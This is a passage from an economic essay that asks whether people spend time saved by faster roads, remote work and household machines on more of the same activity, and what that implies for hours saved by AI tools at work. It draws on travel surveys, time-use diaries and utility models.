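The reply works well over the longest period. At the average speed of 2014, people could have covered their 1965 distance in 204 hours a year, saving 145 hours. Instead they travelled for 361 hours, 12 more than in 1965, which gives an absorption share of about 1.08. That increase is small compared with the possible saving, and it would still be small if the estimate for short walks were somewhat wrong.

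Travellers partly chose their higher speed, but that calculation treats it as something that happened to them. The survey attributes the extra distance mainly to changes in how people travel. Someone who takes a job 30 miles away will probably drive there because it is too far to walk. Longer trips can therefore raise average speed, just as higher speed can lengthen trips.

The reply is less convincing for 2002 to 2014, when there was no large gain in speed to make the fall in travel time look small. National Travel Survey figures imply that average speed fell by about 3 per cent. At that speed, people who kept to 386 hours a year would have travelled about 6,940 miles. People actually travelled 6,488 miles and spent 25 fewer hours doing it.

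Travel time has changed substantially in some places. In the San Francisco Bay Area, it rose by 24 per cent in 16 years. In the United States as a whole, people spent about 51 fewer hours each on travel in 2024 than in 2019. Polzin and colleagues found that Americans made 18 per cent fewer trips but spent only 12 per cent less time travelling. The average trip therefore took longer, and people saved time by making fewer trips rather than by reaching the same places faster.

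## What people do when a trip gets faster or disappears

Looking at how people would use the time saved on one shorter trip is more informative than comparing averages from different years, which can't show whether faster travel made people go farther. Fujii and colleagues (1997), as reported by Mokhtarian and Chen, used linked regressions to estimate how people's days would change if their commute took 10 minutes less. On average, they would spend 7.11 more minutes on activities at home, 1.88 more on activities elsewhere and only 0.36 more on travel.

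With travel as the category, the absorption share is 0.36 / 10, or about 0.04. Under a strict travel time budget, it would be 1. The three figures add up to 9.35 minutes, but even if people spent the missing 0.65 minutes travelling, the share would be only 0.10. Mokhtarian and Chen describe the 0.36 minutes as a rise in total travel time. They must mean travel other than the commute, because otherwise the day would add up to more than 24 hours.

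The extra travel comes to 11 or 12 minutes for each additional hour spent away from home, which is roughly what people would need to reach the extra activities. Golob and McNally (1997), cited in the same review, found that an hour of errands came with about 8 minutes of travel, and an hour of leisure away from home with 5.5 minutes for men and 8.5 for women. On these figures, people travel a little more because they have somewhere else to go, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are filling a daily quota of travel time.

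Goodwin's review put the short-run speed elasticity of road traffic at about 0.5. That can be consistent with the small response Fujii and colleagues found, because Goodwin studied traffic and they studied people's time. Someone who switches from a bus to a car, or from a side street to the faster road, adds a car to the count there without travelling for any longer. Fujii and colleagues' model also describes how people arrange a day, so it can capture an extra visit to a friend but probably not a decision to move house.

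### Farther homes, jobs and shops

When a road gets faster, most of the changes that lead to longer trips take time to arrange. A commuter might move when the lease runs out, or apply for a job that used to be too far away. Metz argues that people use the saved time to travel farther in these ways. The number of trips per person in Britain had stayed fairly steady, so the growth in distance came mainly from longer trips to the same kinds of places.

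Higher speeds can greatly increase the number of places within reach. Suppose supermarkets are evenly spaced and a shopper will drive for up to 15 minutes. If the shopper's speed doubles, the radius they can cover doubles and the area quadruples, so one store within reach becomes four. Metz cites the UK Competition Commission's view in 2000 that three stores within 15 minutes gave people enough choice. The second and third stores may well be worth a longer drive, but the fourth adds little. Someone who already has four stores nearby has less reason to go farther when the road improves, and might just get home earlier. Having more jobs within reach probably continues to benefit people after extra supermarkets have stopped adding much.

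If people respond to faster travel by choosing farther places, they should choose nearer ones when travel slows. The national travel surveys that Duranton and Turner used for US metropolitan areas allow a rough check. The average speed of household car travel fell from 48.4 kilometres an hour in 1995 to 43.9 in 2001. Households would have had to cut their daily distance from 135 kilometres to about 123 to stay within their 1995 total of 148 person-minutes a day. Instead, they travelled as far as before and spent 161 person-minutes a day.

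The drive to work was an exception. It became a kilometre shorter on average and took a minute less, even though speeds fell. Perhaps people adjust where they live and work but won't give up other trips. Two surveys six years apart are weak evidence, but households as a whole did not behave as if they had a fixed number of minutes to spend in the car.

### What happens when cities build more road

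Duranton and Turner studied interstate highways in 228 metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. They used three methods to separate the effect of new roads from planners' habit of building where traffic is growing. Each method gives an elasticity, in this case the percentage rise in distance driven on interstates when the length of interstate lanes rises by one per cent.

| Method | Elasticity |
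|---|---|
| Compare cities with each other, allowing for population and geography | 0.86 |
| Compare changes in road and traffic within each city | 1.00 |
| Use only the differences in road length that old maps predict | 1.03 |

The old maps showed explorers' routes from 1835 to 1850, the railways of 1898 and a 1947 plan for the interstate network. All three help predict where highways are today. The 1947 planners wanted to link the main cities and serve national defence, and the length of highway they gave a city was unrelated to how fast its population was growing at the time. If the maps affect modern traffic only through the roads that followed them, any extra traffic they predict must result from the roads. Duranton and Turner consider an elasticity of 1.03 the most defensible estimate. Earlier studies, many covering only California, had generally found elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7.

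The three methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence that new highways create traffic. But between 1983 and 2003, interstate lanes in the average metropolitan area increased by only about 12 per cent, while the distance driven on them more than doubled. With an elasticity of about 1, the new lanes would explain only a small part of that growth.

Duranton and Turner also estimated who was doing the extra driving when a city's interstates grew by 10 per cent.

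| Source of the extra traffic | Share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Lorries | 19 to 29% |
| More driving per household | 9 to 39% |
| People moving to the city | 5 to 21% |
| Traffic from other roads | 0 to 10% |

The range for households is wide because the surveys recorded how far people drove but not on which roads. Households drove about 1.1 per cent farther in total. This extra driving accounts for 9 per cent of the new interstate traffic if they spread it evenly over all the roads they used, and 39 per cent if they did all of it on interstates. Even at 39 per cent, most of the new traffic would have come from lorries, newcomers and drivers from other roads. The upper limits for the four sources together only just account for the whole increase.

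### Why a full road does not show that travel time is fixed

A road-length elasticity of 1 is very different from a speed elasticity of 1. If a city has 10 per cent more lanes and 10 per cent more traffic, each lane is as busy as before, and cars probably move at about the old speed. Drivers then have no saved time to put back into travel. A household that drives 1.1 per cent farther at the old speed also spends 1.1 per cent longer in the car, which for the average household in 2001 would have been less than two person-minutes a day.

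When a new lane opens, traffic speeds up, and people who were put off by the slower road start driving on it until it is slow enough to put off the next driver. This can happen whether or not people have travel time budgets. Duranton and Turner found no evidence that providing more public transport reduces driving, which is what we would expect if new drivers take the space left by those who switch to the bus.

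Metz gives the example of the bypass around Newbury, England. Planners had forecast at most 10 per cent of induced traffic, but an evaluation five years after the bypass opened found traffic flows of up to twice the level predicted. However, traffic counts don't show how long each driver spent travelling that day, or whether they had driven somewhere closer before the bypass existed.

Travel diaries could show whether people spend less time travelling when a trip gets faster. Metz points out that taking five minutes off each leg of a regular commute would cut a person's yearly travel time by about 10 per cent, which a well-designed diary survey should be able to detect. He found no published study that had looked for such a saving after a road opened, and suggested that planners were so sure of it that nobody had thought it worth checking. The estimate by Fujii and colleagues comes close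 to answering the question for the short run, and suggests that commuters would use nearly all of the saved time for things other than travel.

### What absorbed time is worth

This argument mattered to British transport planners because time savings made up around 80 per cent of the measured benefits of major road schemes. Metz asked where the savings used to justify about £100 billion of road spending over twenty years had gone, since the average person still travelled for as long as before. He thinks people eventually use the saved time to travel farther, so he concluded that in the long run the time savings are worth nothing and the benefit is better access.

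Metz rejects the possibility that people would have spent even longer travelling if the roads had not been built, because yearly spending on roads varied between £3.5 billion and £6.4 billion with no visible effect on average travel time. This isn't a strong test, because the roads built in any one year are a small addition to the national network, and their effect on the average person could easily be too small for the survey to detect.

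Economists also have evidence that people value saved time, since some drivers will pay a toll to use a quicker road. Metz accepts that such choices are consistent with people saving time on the day of the trip. But the studies usually don't record what drivers do with the saved time, and it might go to another trip later in the week.

The journal's editor, David Banister, expected disagreement and invited replies in a note printed above the article. The note quoted the referees, one of whom called the article provocative and its subject "an area of contested points". The dispute was still going ten years later, when Mackie, Batley and Worsley published a response to Metz, in a different journal, about using time savings to value transport investments.

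One defence of the usual method, set out by Metz himself, is that time savings give a cautious estimate of the benefit even if travellers don't keep them. Take the commuter who saves six minutes each way and then moves farther out. Over 225 working days a year, the saving is 45 hours, worth £450 if the commuter values an hour at £10. Suppose the new house is £800 a year cheaper after paying for the extra petrol. The commuter could have stayed put and kept the 45 hours, but preferred the £800. A planner who recorded a benefit of £450 would have been wrong about what the commuter did with the time and understated how much the road was worth to the commuter.

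Time saved on a trip still has value if people choose to spend it travelling to a farther destination. A survey that measured only total travel time would show no change and miss this benefit.

Metz has several objections to using time savings as a cautious estimate of the benefit. If people enjoy travelling, part of the benefit of a longer trip comes from the journey, and the destination may be worth less than the time they gave up. Longer trips also impose costs on other people. Metz cites a study of nine new urban roads in which the accident rate fell by 18 per cent but induced traffic came to 16 per cent, so the number of accidents hardly changed. And if many commuters want the cheaper houses, prices there will rise and landowners will collect some of the benefit.

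Hoffmann thinks both sides are partly right. People do get from one given place to another faster after a road improves, but they use most of the time saved to reach more places. Businesses also respond. If two towns make similar goods, a better road lets the cheaper producer sell in both, which lowers prices for customers, but the other town may lose jobs. A count of minutes saved includes neither effect. Yet Hoffmann reported in 2023 that time savings between locations still made up 70 to 80 per cent of the benefits in a typical appraisal, so planners were relying on them about as heavily as when Metz wrote.

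### When the commute disappears

A faster road makes every extra kilometre quicker to travel, whereas working from home removes a trip without speeding up any other, so it comes closer to just giving people time. The pandemic removed the commute for millions of workers at once, most of whom had not asked to work from home. But nearly everything else about their lives changed in the same weeks, which makes the effect of the saved time hard to isolate.

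Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2020), writing for VoxEU, surveyed Americans aged 20 to 64 who had earned at least $20,000 the year before. Before the pandemic, American commuters spent an average of 54 minutes a day commuting. Respondents who were working from home said they spent 35 per cent of the time they saved on their main job, 18 per cent on indoor leisure, about 30 per cent on childcare, outdoor leisure and second jobs combined, and the rest on chores, shopping and home improvement.

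Paid working hours fell among people working from home, although they should have risen if 35 per cent of the time saved went into people's main jobs. When Barrero, Bloom and Davis asked people working from home how long they worked for pay, the average was 32 hours a week, down from 36.4 in 2019, which the researchers express as a drop of 38 minutes a day. That drop equals 70 per cent of the commuting time saved, according to *Inventors Are Eyeing Your Home Office*, an article from the University of Chicago's business school.

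That comparison understates the fall in working hours, because 38 minutes is the average daily drop over all seven days, whereas people commuted only on working days. Averaged over five days, the drop is 53 minutes, almost exactly as long as the average commute. On these figures, someone who began working from home gained about an hour and three-quarters each working day, half from the commute and half from working fewer hours. The absorption share for paid work would then be below zero, not 0.35. Some of the fall may have occurred because firms had less work to offer in a recession.

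Barrero, Bloom and Davis suggest that people answered about the time of day when they used to commute. Someone who once drove from eight until half past might now start work at eight and truthfully report that they spend the saved time working. If they then stop an hour early to look after a child, they work less in total, but their answer doesn't show it.

*Time Savings when Working from Home* (Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues, 2023) asked workers in 27 countries nearly the same question in 2021 and 2022. Almost 19,000 of them had worked mainly from home at some point in the pandemic. Each day at home saved them an average of 72 minutes of commuting.

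| Country | Minutes saved per day at home | To jobs | To leisure | To care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 102 | 46% | 31% | 12% |
| Japan | 100 | 32% | 39% | 9% |
| Singapore | 94 | 53% | 27% | 6% |
| United Kingdom | 73 | 38% | 39% | 9% |
| Germany | 65 | 31% | 46% | 8% |
| United States | 55 | 42% | 35% | 8% |
| Serbia | 51 | 35% | 35% | 17% |
| Average of 27 countries | 72 | 40% | 34% | 11% |

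Going by these answers, a day at home added about 50 minutes of work in Singapore but only 20 in Germany. Differences this large suggest that people don't give a standard fraction of saved time to their jobs. Family circumstances matter too. Women living with children under 14 put about 11 more minutes a day into care than women without.

Aksoy and colleagues estimated that remote work saved about two hours a week per worker in 2021 and 2022, averaged over all workers, including those who never work from home. They expected the saving to settle at about one hour a week after the pandemic, or 2.2 per cent of the time spent working and commuting.

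Both surveys offered a fixed list of answers, and neither list included sleep or other travel. Anyone who used the time to sleep had to report it under another answer or leave it out. The surveys also don't show whether people replaced the commute with other trips, as they would if they kept to a travel time budget.

### What time diaries show

Time diaries avoid these problems because people don't have to say where the saved minutes went. *What Have Workers Done with the Time Freed up by Commuting Less?* (2022), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, Liberty Street Economics, used American diaries to compare states where commuting fell a lot with states where it fell less. In the states where commuting fell more, employed people worked fewer hours and spent more time on leisure and sleep. The result was similar for full-time workers alone.

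This supports the fall in hours that Barrero, Bloom and Davis found, but some of the effects are suspiciously large. For each hour of commuting that people lost, their leisure time alone or with their household rose by 2.3 hours, which is more than the lost commute could free up. Shorter working hours would explain some of the extra leisure, and people who could not meet friends probably moved some of their leisure indoors. States where more people stopped commuting may also have had stricter pandemic rules, which would make the effect of the lost commute look larger than it was.

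*How did the remote work revolution change our work and leisure time?* (Pabilonia and Vernon, 2025) uses time diaries to compare American employees in 2017–18 and 2023–24. Before the pandemic, remote workers did less paid work than people who went in to a workplace, but by 2023–24 the difference had largely disappeared. Working from home still saved about 55 minutes of commuting a day, and people spent this time on things other than work. Fully remote men had more leisure, men who split their week between home and office slept more, and fully remote women did more housework.

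Remote workers' hours probably changed partly because different people were working remotely. Working from home was rare in 2017, and some parents chose it to fit a job around their children. Once whole offices were doing it, remote workers became more like everyone else. If the groups are now comparable, the later diaries suggest that people spent roughly none of the saved commuting time on paid work. The result is slightly different when only working days are counted, with women at home working as long as women at a workplace and men at home working less than men at a workplace.

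British diaries show that remote workers do less paid work. In *The Changing Nature of Work*, Foliano, Riley and Brown (2025) analysed 7,555 weekday diaries from 2020 to 2025, all from days with at least four hours of paid work. For most comparisons they used diaries from November 2022 onwards, after the lockdowns. Remote workers spent over an hour less travelling than people at a workplace. They slept more, did more housework and caring, and spent more time on health-related leisure. They also did some of their work later in the afternoon.

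Foliano and colleagues found that remote workers more often combined work with leisure activities and rated themselves as slightly less productive. If someone has the television on while answering emails, a diary may count all of that time as work. Even a careful count of working hours might therefore overstate how much time people spend on their jobs.

Remote workers in Britain travelled less because they did not replace the lost commute with other trips. This is hard to reconcile with a constant travel time budget.

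People who commute less often might still spend the saved time on travel in the long run. Someone who commutes 30 minutes each way, five days a week, travels for five hours. If they had to go in only two days a week, they could live 75 minutes from the office and still travel for five hours. Moving that far takes planning, and some people may be waiting to see whether their employer calls them back to the office. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* for 2025 found that 35 per cent of employed people did at least some of their work at home on the days they worked, so many may now feel sure enough to move.

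### Why a lost commute is closer to AI than a faster road

Remote work and AI both raise the question of whether people's paid jobs take up the time they save, whereas a faster road raises the question of whether people spend it on more travel. Both save time on working days, when people have work to do and colleagues who may want something from them. AI can also eliminate a task, as remote work eliminates the drive to the office. Someone who no longer has to write up the minutes of a meeting has a free half-hour, whether or not there are other meetings to write up.

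However, employers didn't pay for most commutes, so workers who stopped commuting could decide whether to spend any of the saved time on their jobs. When AI saves an employee an hour on a report, the employer is still paying for that hour, and the employee usually can't take it off without permission. We should therefore expect employees to keep less of the time that AI saves than remote workers kept of their commuting time.

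In one way, a faster road is a better comparison for AI than a cancelled commute. The road makes each extra kilometre quicker to travel, just as AI makes each extra report quicker to write, and this gives people a reason to want more of them. Cancelling a commute doesn't make any task at work quicker, so it doesn't make extra work more worthwhile. That is partly why remote workers could keep the time they saved.

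## Why travel time might stay steady, and which reasons apply to paid work

Steady average travel time can help predict working hours only if the cause of that steadiness also applies to paid work. Hupkes (1982), in *The law of constant travel time and trip-rates*, acknowledged the complaint that the "law" was an "incomprehensible black box" and set out to explain it. Other researchers have since looked for the cause in biology, urban growth and ordinary economics. Their explanations lead to quite different forecasts of how people will use an hour that AI saves.

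### A desired amount of travel

Hupkes thought people benefit from travel itself. The first part of the day's travel is welcome, but boredom and fatigue set in, and eventually each further minute makes the day worse. Someone free to choose would stop near that point, so a faster car would take them farther in the same time. Michon, whose work Hupkes cites, put more weight on routine. People like their days to have a fixed shape, and if travel takes too much of the day, they feel stress until they change jobs or move house. Anas (2014), in *Why Are Urban Travel Times So Stable?*, reports a similar argument from Vilhelmson, who found that groups of Swedes averaged 79 minutes a day whatever the size of their city, though individuals within each group differed greatly.

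Mokhtarian and Salomon (2001), in *How Derived is the Demand for Travel?*, looked for a desired travel time among more than 1,900 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area. They called their evidence "suggestive", partly because people who say they enjoy a trip may be thinking of the destination. In UC Davis' *Commuting May Have Its Merits*, the ideal commute among 1,300 employed residents of the same area averaged 16 minutes, and fewer than 2 per cent wanted one under five minutes. In Redmond and Mokhtarian's *The Positive Utility of the Commute* (2001), 52 per cent of people commuted for longer than they wanted and 7 per cent for less.

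People may well have an ideal commute time, but most have a different one. Someone who drives for 30 minutes and would prefer 16 has no reason to use the first few minutes that a new road saves for more travel. This fits Fujii and colleagues' finding that commuters would spend almost none of a ten-minute saving on other travel.

Fatigue can also limit travel, even if nobody has a target for daily travel time. In a model from *Understanding the variability of daily travel-time expenditures using GPS trajectory data* (2015), drivers weigh the benefit of each new activity against the time they have already spent driving that day. The benefits are random, yet the simulated spread of daily driving times closely resembles the real one. If every trip took half as long, these drivers would make more trips, though not necessarily twice as many. Mokhtarian and Chen cite a study by Ma and Goulias (1998)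 in which people who had already done more that day tended to make shorter trips. Either tiredness or having less of the day left would explain this.

People tire of work too, and many enjoy it up to a point. If they have an ideal number of working hours, those who now work more than that would want to take the hours AI saves as free time, and those who work less would want to fill them with more work. But few employees can go home once they reach their ideal.

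### A fixed energy budget

In *Energy and Scaling Laws in Human Travel Behaviour*, Kölbl and Helbing proposed that people have a daily budget of bodily energy for travel, rather than a time budget. They used British travel surveys from 1972 to 1998 and looked at days on which people used only one means of transport apart from walking. People who only walked averaged 40 minutes a day, while bus users averaged 67, car drivers 75 and train passengers 153. Walking is the most tiring of these and sitting on a train the least, so they suggested that everyone uses about 615 kilojoules (roughly 150 kilocalories) a day on travel.

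The match for driving is very loose. Drivers use 4.2 kilojoules a minute on ordinary roads and 13.4 in a city at rush hour, according to laboratory measurements, so a budget of 615 kilojoules would allow between 46 and 146 minutes of driving. The theory also implies that people drive for less time as traffic gets worse, but Mokhtarian and Chen cite several studies in which driving times rose with congestion. According to *Spatial Networks* (2010), Hubert and Toint criticised the constant energy budget after examining surveys from France, Britain and Belgium.

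Kölbl and Helbing hoped to extend the idea beyond travel, and expected manual workers to spend a smaller share of their energy on travel than office workers. But physical energy makes little difference for most of the work that AI speeds up. Sitting uses about 1.5 kilojoules a minute, whether in an office or in front of a television.

Mental effort is more relevant. *A Theory of the Production and Allocation of Effort* analyses how longer hours affect fatigue and earnings, and how a firm's characteristics affect the effort its workers supply. An AI tool that takes over tedious formatting might leave an analyst fresh enough to work longer. If it takes over the easy reports and leaves only the difficult ones, the analyst may tire sooner. Whether hours rise or fall depends on which tasks the tool removes, so a limit on effort doesn't imply that hours stay the same.

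### Causes that happen to cancel

Average travel time could be steady only because opposing trends happen to cancel out. Goodwin, quoted by Mokhtarian and Chen, suggested viewing it as an "interplay of offsetting causes and effects". For example, more women taking jobs might raise the average while more people retiring lowers it. If one of these trends stopped, the average would start to change. Goodwin's *The Usefulness of Travel Budgets* (2003, first published in 1981) recommends treating the time and money people spend on travel as variables rather than constants of behaviour.

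Goodwin also considered whether some people's increases in travel time might offset other people's decreases. Mokhtarian and Chen reply that something would have to make the increases and decreases balance, and that researchers don't understand what it could be.

If travel time is steady by accident, we can't infer anything from it about work. Average working hours may also have been steady in some country for some years, perhaps because part-time workers worked longer shifts while full-time workers cut back. AI would be a new influence on those hours, and there is no reason to expect another influence to cancel it out.

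### Time left over from the rest of the day

Anas describes an informal argument by Hägerstrand (1973) that travel and leisure can't vary much because the fixed parts of the day leave little room for them. Eight hours of sleep, eight of work and one of personal care leave seven hours. In Mokhtarian and Chen's version, an average person has only one or two hours left for travel after everything that is essential or more desirable.

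Seven hours is a lot, however, and a person could travel for two hours a day instead of one by watching less television. The argument gives a reason why people don't travel for five hours a day, but not why the average would return to 66 minutes after a road gets faster.

This explanation is even less useful for paid work, because it assumes that people fit travel around a fixed eight hours of work. It therefore can't explain why working hours would stay fixed when AI arrives.

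### Cities that spread until the commute is tolerable

People can also keep their commute steady by choosing where to live and work. This is the rational locator hypothesis, from *The Rational Locator* (Levinson and Kumar, 1994). The evidence behind it, as summarized in *The Rational Locator Reexamined*, is that people who drove to work alone in the Washington area took as long in 1988 as in 1957 and 1968, even though distances and congestion had increased. Some traffic had moved from slow city streets to faster suburban routes. But total daily travel time in the same area rose between 1968 and 1988, so choosing where to live and work could have kept commutes steady without keeping total daily travel time constant.

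Anas compared the 49 largest American metropolitan areas in 2000 and found that commutes were only 7.7 per cent longer in areas with twice as many workers. In a simple model of a city with every job at the centre, doubling the population would lengthen the average commute by 41 per cent. Commutes lengthen less in real cities because jobs spread out along with homes. Anas also simulated Chicago with 24 per cent more people and no new roads. The average commute rose from 30.3 to 31.7 minutes. Some people switched to public transport, homes and jobs moved slightly closer together, and people made fewer and shorter trips for other purposes.

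The simulation shows that such adjustments could be large enough, but not that they happened. It covers only the case where travel gets slower and people avoid some of the delay. The simulated people have no preferred travel time, and Anas writes that economists would see no psychological reason for one.

The nearest equivalent for work is a market adjusting to a faster way of producing something. A freelance analyst who gets an AI tool before anyone else can finish early for the same money. Once rivals have the tool, clients may offer less per report, and the analyst would need to write more reports to earn as much as before. House prices and traffic can offset some of a commuter's gain in much the same way. The market would take months or years to adjust, so a short trial of the tool would miss the effect.

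### Constant time without a budget

Economists can derive a constant travel time from ordinary preferences. The approach comes from *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (Becker, 1965), which treats a household as a small factory that combines goods and time to make the things it wants. An evening at the theatre costs the ticket price plus what the playgoer could have earned in that time. People compare the benefit of spending an hour one way with the benefit of spending it another way.

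Suppose someone has *H* hours to divide between travel and everything else. If they travel for *T* hours at speed *v*, they cover a distance of *vT* and have *H* − *T* hours left. Suppose also that each extra kilometre is worth less than the one before, and likewise each extra hour of other activities. A simple way to write this is

utility = *a* ln(*vT*) + (1 − *a*) ln(*H* − *T*)

where *a*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the person puts on distance. A little more travel adds *a*/*T* to utility for each extra hour and takes away (1 − *a*)/(*H* − *T*). The best choice makes these equal:

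*a*/*T* = (1 − *a*)/(*H* − *T*), which gives *T* = *aH*

Travel time in this model does not depend on speed. A faster road lets the person cover more distance in each minute, but they already cover more distance and so value the extra less. With logarithms, these two effects cancel exactly. With 16 waking hours and a weight of 0.07 on travel, the person travels for 67 minutes a day at any speed. Counting the places within reach, which grow with the square of the distance, would increase the weight on travel, but travel time would still not depend on speed.

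Zahavi's UMOT model assumed a time budget as a limit. Here the constant travel time is a result, and nobody needs to have a budget in mind. Zahavi later helped build a model of this general kind. *A utility-theory travel demand model incorporating travel budgets* (Golob, Beckmann and Zahavi, 1981) used utility theory to allow for stable averages in both the time and the money people spend on travel. Van Wee and colleagues note that Zahavi's later work no longer concluded that a time budget exists.

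The formula predicts that people travel more when they have more time available. A Dutch paper, *A Time Budget Hypothesis as Explanation of Traffic Demand*, proposed the same rule, that people on average spend a constant fraction of their available time on trips. Kitamura and colleagues (1992), cited by Mokhtarian and Chen, found that travel time is roughly proportional to the hours left after work. If AI shortened the working day, people would probably spend some of the freed time travelling.

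But logarithms are a special case, because they imply that the elasticity of substitution between distance and other uses of time, a measure of how readily people give up one for the other, is exactly 1. If the elasticity has some other value *σ*, multiplying speed by *s* multiplies the ratio of travel time to other time by *s*^(*σ*−1). Suppose someone travels for an hour a day at 30 kilometres an hour and has 15 other waking hours, and their speed then doubles.

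| Elasticity of substitution | Travel time after the change | Distance | Absorption share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poorer substitutes) | 43 minutes | 43 km | 0.44 |
| 1 | 60 minutes | 60 km | 1 |
| 1.5 (closer substitutes) | 83 minutes | 83 km | 1.76 |

If going farther is a poor substitute for time at home, travellers who get a faster road will spend much of the saved time at home. If it is a close substitute, they may give up more of the evening to travel. TransportXtra's *Travel demand* suggests that British travel per person stopped growing because most people already had enough choice of places to go, which would put them nearer the first case. The theory gives no reason why the elasticity should be exactly 1, so constant travel time would be something of a coincidence.

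### The same reasoning applied to wages

The formula can be applied to paid work, with hourly pay in place of speed and what the pay can buy in place of distance. A person with these preferences works a constant share of their available hours, however high the wage.

Suppose someone with 16 waking hours values earnings and free time equally. At £20 an hour they work 8 hours and earn £160. Their pay then rises to £25, which brings in the same two effects that pull on Harford's freelance programmer:

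- **Substitution effect.** To see this effect alone, imagine a daily charge of £40, so that 8 hours of work still brings in £160. Because an hour off now costs £25, the person would work 8.8 hours.
- **Income effect.** Without the charge, the person is £40 a day better off and uses part of the gain to buy free time. They go back to 8 hours.

The two effects are 48 minutes each, in opposite directions. They cancel only because of the preferences assumed here. Someone who also received £40 a day in rent would work 7 hours at the lower wage and 7.2 at the higher one, because the rent doesn't rise with the wage, which makes the income effect weaker. Becker read the long historical fall in working hours as a sign that income effects had been stronger than substitution effects.

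Becker also noticed that the effects reverse when time outside work becomes more productive. If AI halves the time it takes to plan a holiday, time off becomes more attractive, which is a reason to work less. But people may also want more holidays, which is a reason to work more to pay for them. AI could therefore affect working hours differently depending on whether people use it at the office or at home.

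### When pay doesn't follow output

A traveller who goes faster gets the extra distance, but an employee who writes reports faster may not get any extra pay. Suppose the analyst who works 25 per cent faster with AI is a freelancer who used to work 8 hours a day at £20 an hour. If the fee for each report stays the same, the analyst now earns £25 an hour, and the reasoning about wages applies in full. If clients cut the fee by a fifth, hourly pay returns to £20, so there is no income or substitution effect and no reason to want longer or shorter hours than before.

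An employee on an unchanged hourly wage is in the same position. They would still like to work 8 hours, but the firm now needs only 6.4 hours of work for the same number of reports. They can work the other 1.6 hours only if the firm wants more reports or has other work to offer.

For a salaried employee, an extra hour usually brings no extra pay. If the analyst may go home once the day's reports are done, they have good reason to leave 1.6 hours early, unless they are hoping for a promotion or worried about losing the job. If they do leave early, the absorption share is zero. If the contract instead requires 8 hours for the same salary, the analyst stays until the end of the day, and the payroll shows no change in hours whether they would rather work 6 hours or 10.

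Contract hours therefore look like a time budget in the data, but the agreement with the employer keeps them steady. Nothing comparable makes a driver travel for 66 minutes. Contracts also specify when people must be at work more than how hard they must work, so workers may take some of the saved time as leisure on the job if the employer's targets allow it. Becker observed that employers partly control working time in the short run, while in the long run workers can look for another employer. If AI makes people want shorter hours, the change may appear first among those who switch jobs or negotiate a new contract.

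If working hours stay steady after AI arrives, that would be only weak evidence for a time budget, because several of these explanations allow for steady hours. More specific evidence is needed to distinguish between the explanations.

| Explanation | What it implies for hours that AI saves | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Desired amount | People who work more than they want bank them; people who work less absorb them | Preferred hours, recorded before workers get the tool |
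| Limited energy or effort | Longer hours if AI removes tiring tasks, shorter if it leaves only those | Fatigue and hours among workers who lose different tasks |
| Offsetting causes | No forecast | Hours for each group of workers, not just the average |
| Time left over | No forecast for work; shorter hours would leave more time for travel | Diaries from people before and after their hours change |
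| Adjustment by others, as in cities | Workers bank time at first, then lose some of it as fees fall | Fees and hours over several years |
| Income and substitution effects | Hours change only if hourly pay does, and could go either way | Freelancers whose fees fell compared with those whose fees held |
| Contract hours | Paid hours stay the same; the time goes to other tasks or to breaks | Hours of people who change jobs or contracts |

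## What happened to time saved by household machines and by industry

Machines sped up both housework and paid work long before AI, and the records of each cover most of a century, long enough for habits, prices and contracts to adjust. Housework is the clearer test of whether people keep time budgets constant, because a full-time homemaker has no contract that keeps her at work once she has finished.

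In *Fridges and washing machines liberated women* (2009), Cardia says that between 1890 and 1950 the share of American households with running water rose from 25 to 83 per cent, and the share with electricity rose from 8 to 94 per cent.

In the 1920s the US Department of Agriculture asked homemakers to keep seven-day diaries. Hildegarde Kneeland, who worked on the project, reported that more than 2,000 women averaged slightly over 51 hours of housework a week, according to the National Agricultural Library's *USDA Time-Use Studies*. Most were middle-class women on farms and in villages.

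In *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974), Joann Vanek compared twelve of these diary studies with a national survey from 1965 and found that full-time homemakers in the 1960s spent slightly more time on housework than those of the 1920s. Women with paid jobs did less than their mothers and grandmothers had. In *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, Ramey (2008) used the early studies to calculate an average of 51.9 hours a week for homemakers, with little difference between farms and towns or between the 1920s and the 1950s.

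By 1965, homemakers spent less time on cooking and clothes than in the 1920s but more on looking after people, shopping, driving and paying bills. They saved time if we count only cooking, but if we count all housework, other tasks took up the time they saved.

### More washing, fewer maids

In *Less Work For Mother?*, an article for *Invention & Technology*, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan tried to explain what happened to the time that household machines saved. Laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. Housewives began changing two sheets a week instead of one, and teenagers changed their underwear every day instead of every weekend. By the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. For laundry, the absorption share was above 1, because women spent all the time the washing machine could have saved them on more laundry,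 plus another 24 minutes a week.

Housewives took over some of that washing from paid workers. Many families, including some very poor ones, had paid a laundress or a commercial laundry until they bought a machine. Servants were also becoming less common, and a housewife interviewed in the 1920s said, "My labor-saving devices just about offset my lack of a maid." Cowan's figures imply about 91 servants for every thousand households in 1910 and 58 in 1920. Ramey estimates that servants did eight hours of housework a week for the average household in 1900 and one hour by 1950.

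So part of the saving was money, because the household spent less on wages, while the housewife worked as long as before. An analyst whose AI tool replaces a research assistant could also end up working as long as before.

Cars added a different kind of work. Once most families had one, grocers, bakers and doctors stopped coming to the house, so housewives drove to them instead. Cowan quotes a 1974 estimate that women spent about one full working day a week on the road and in shops, up from less than two hours in the 1920s.

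Joel Mokyr, an economic historian whose work Ramey describes, argues that standards rose because people learned in the same decades that germs cause disease and that diet affects health, which made a clean house and a proper dinner seem more important. If he is right, housewives would have wanted more cleaning even without the machines, and the machines kept their hours from rising, so the steady total would be partly a coincidence.

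### A steady average made of large changes

Other estimates show a much steeper fall in housework. The article that quotes Cardia puts household chores at 58 hours a week in 1900 and 18 in 1975. The economist Stanley Lebergott estimated that housewives' weekly hours of housework fell by about 42 between 1900 and 1966. Ramey found that Lebergott's starting figure came from the wrong table in a 1917 dissertation. That table counted the work of everyone in the household, including hired help, for a total of 102 hours, of which the housewife did 56. Lebergott's second source was an activist's hypothetical example.

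Ramey's own estimates, in hours a week, cover men and employed women as well.

| Group, aged 18 to 64 | Early 1900s | 1960s | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married women without paid jobs | 58 | 52.5 | 45 |
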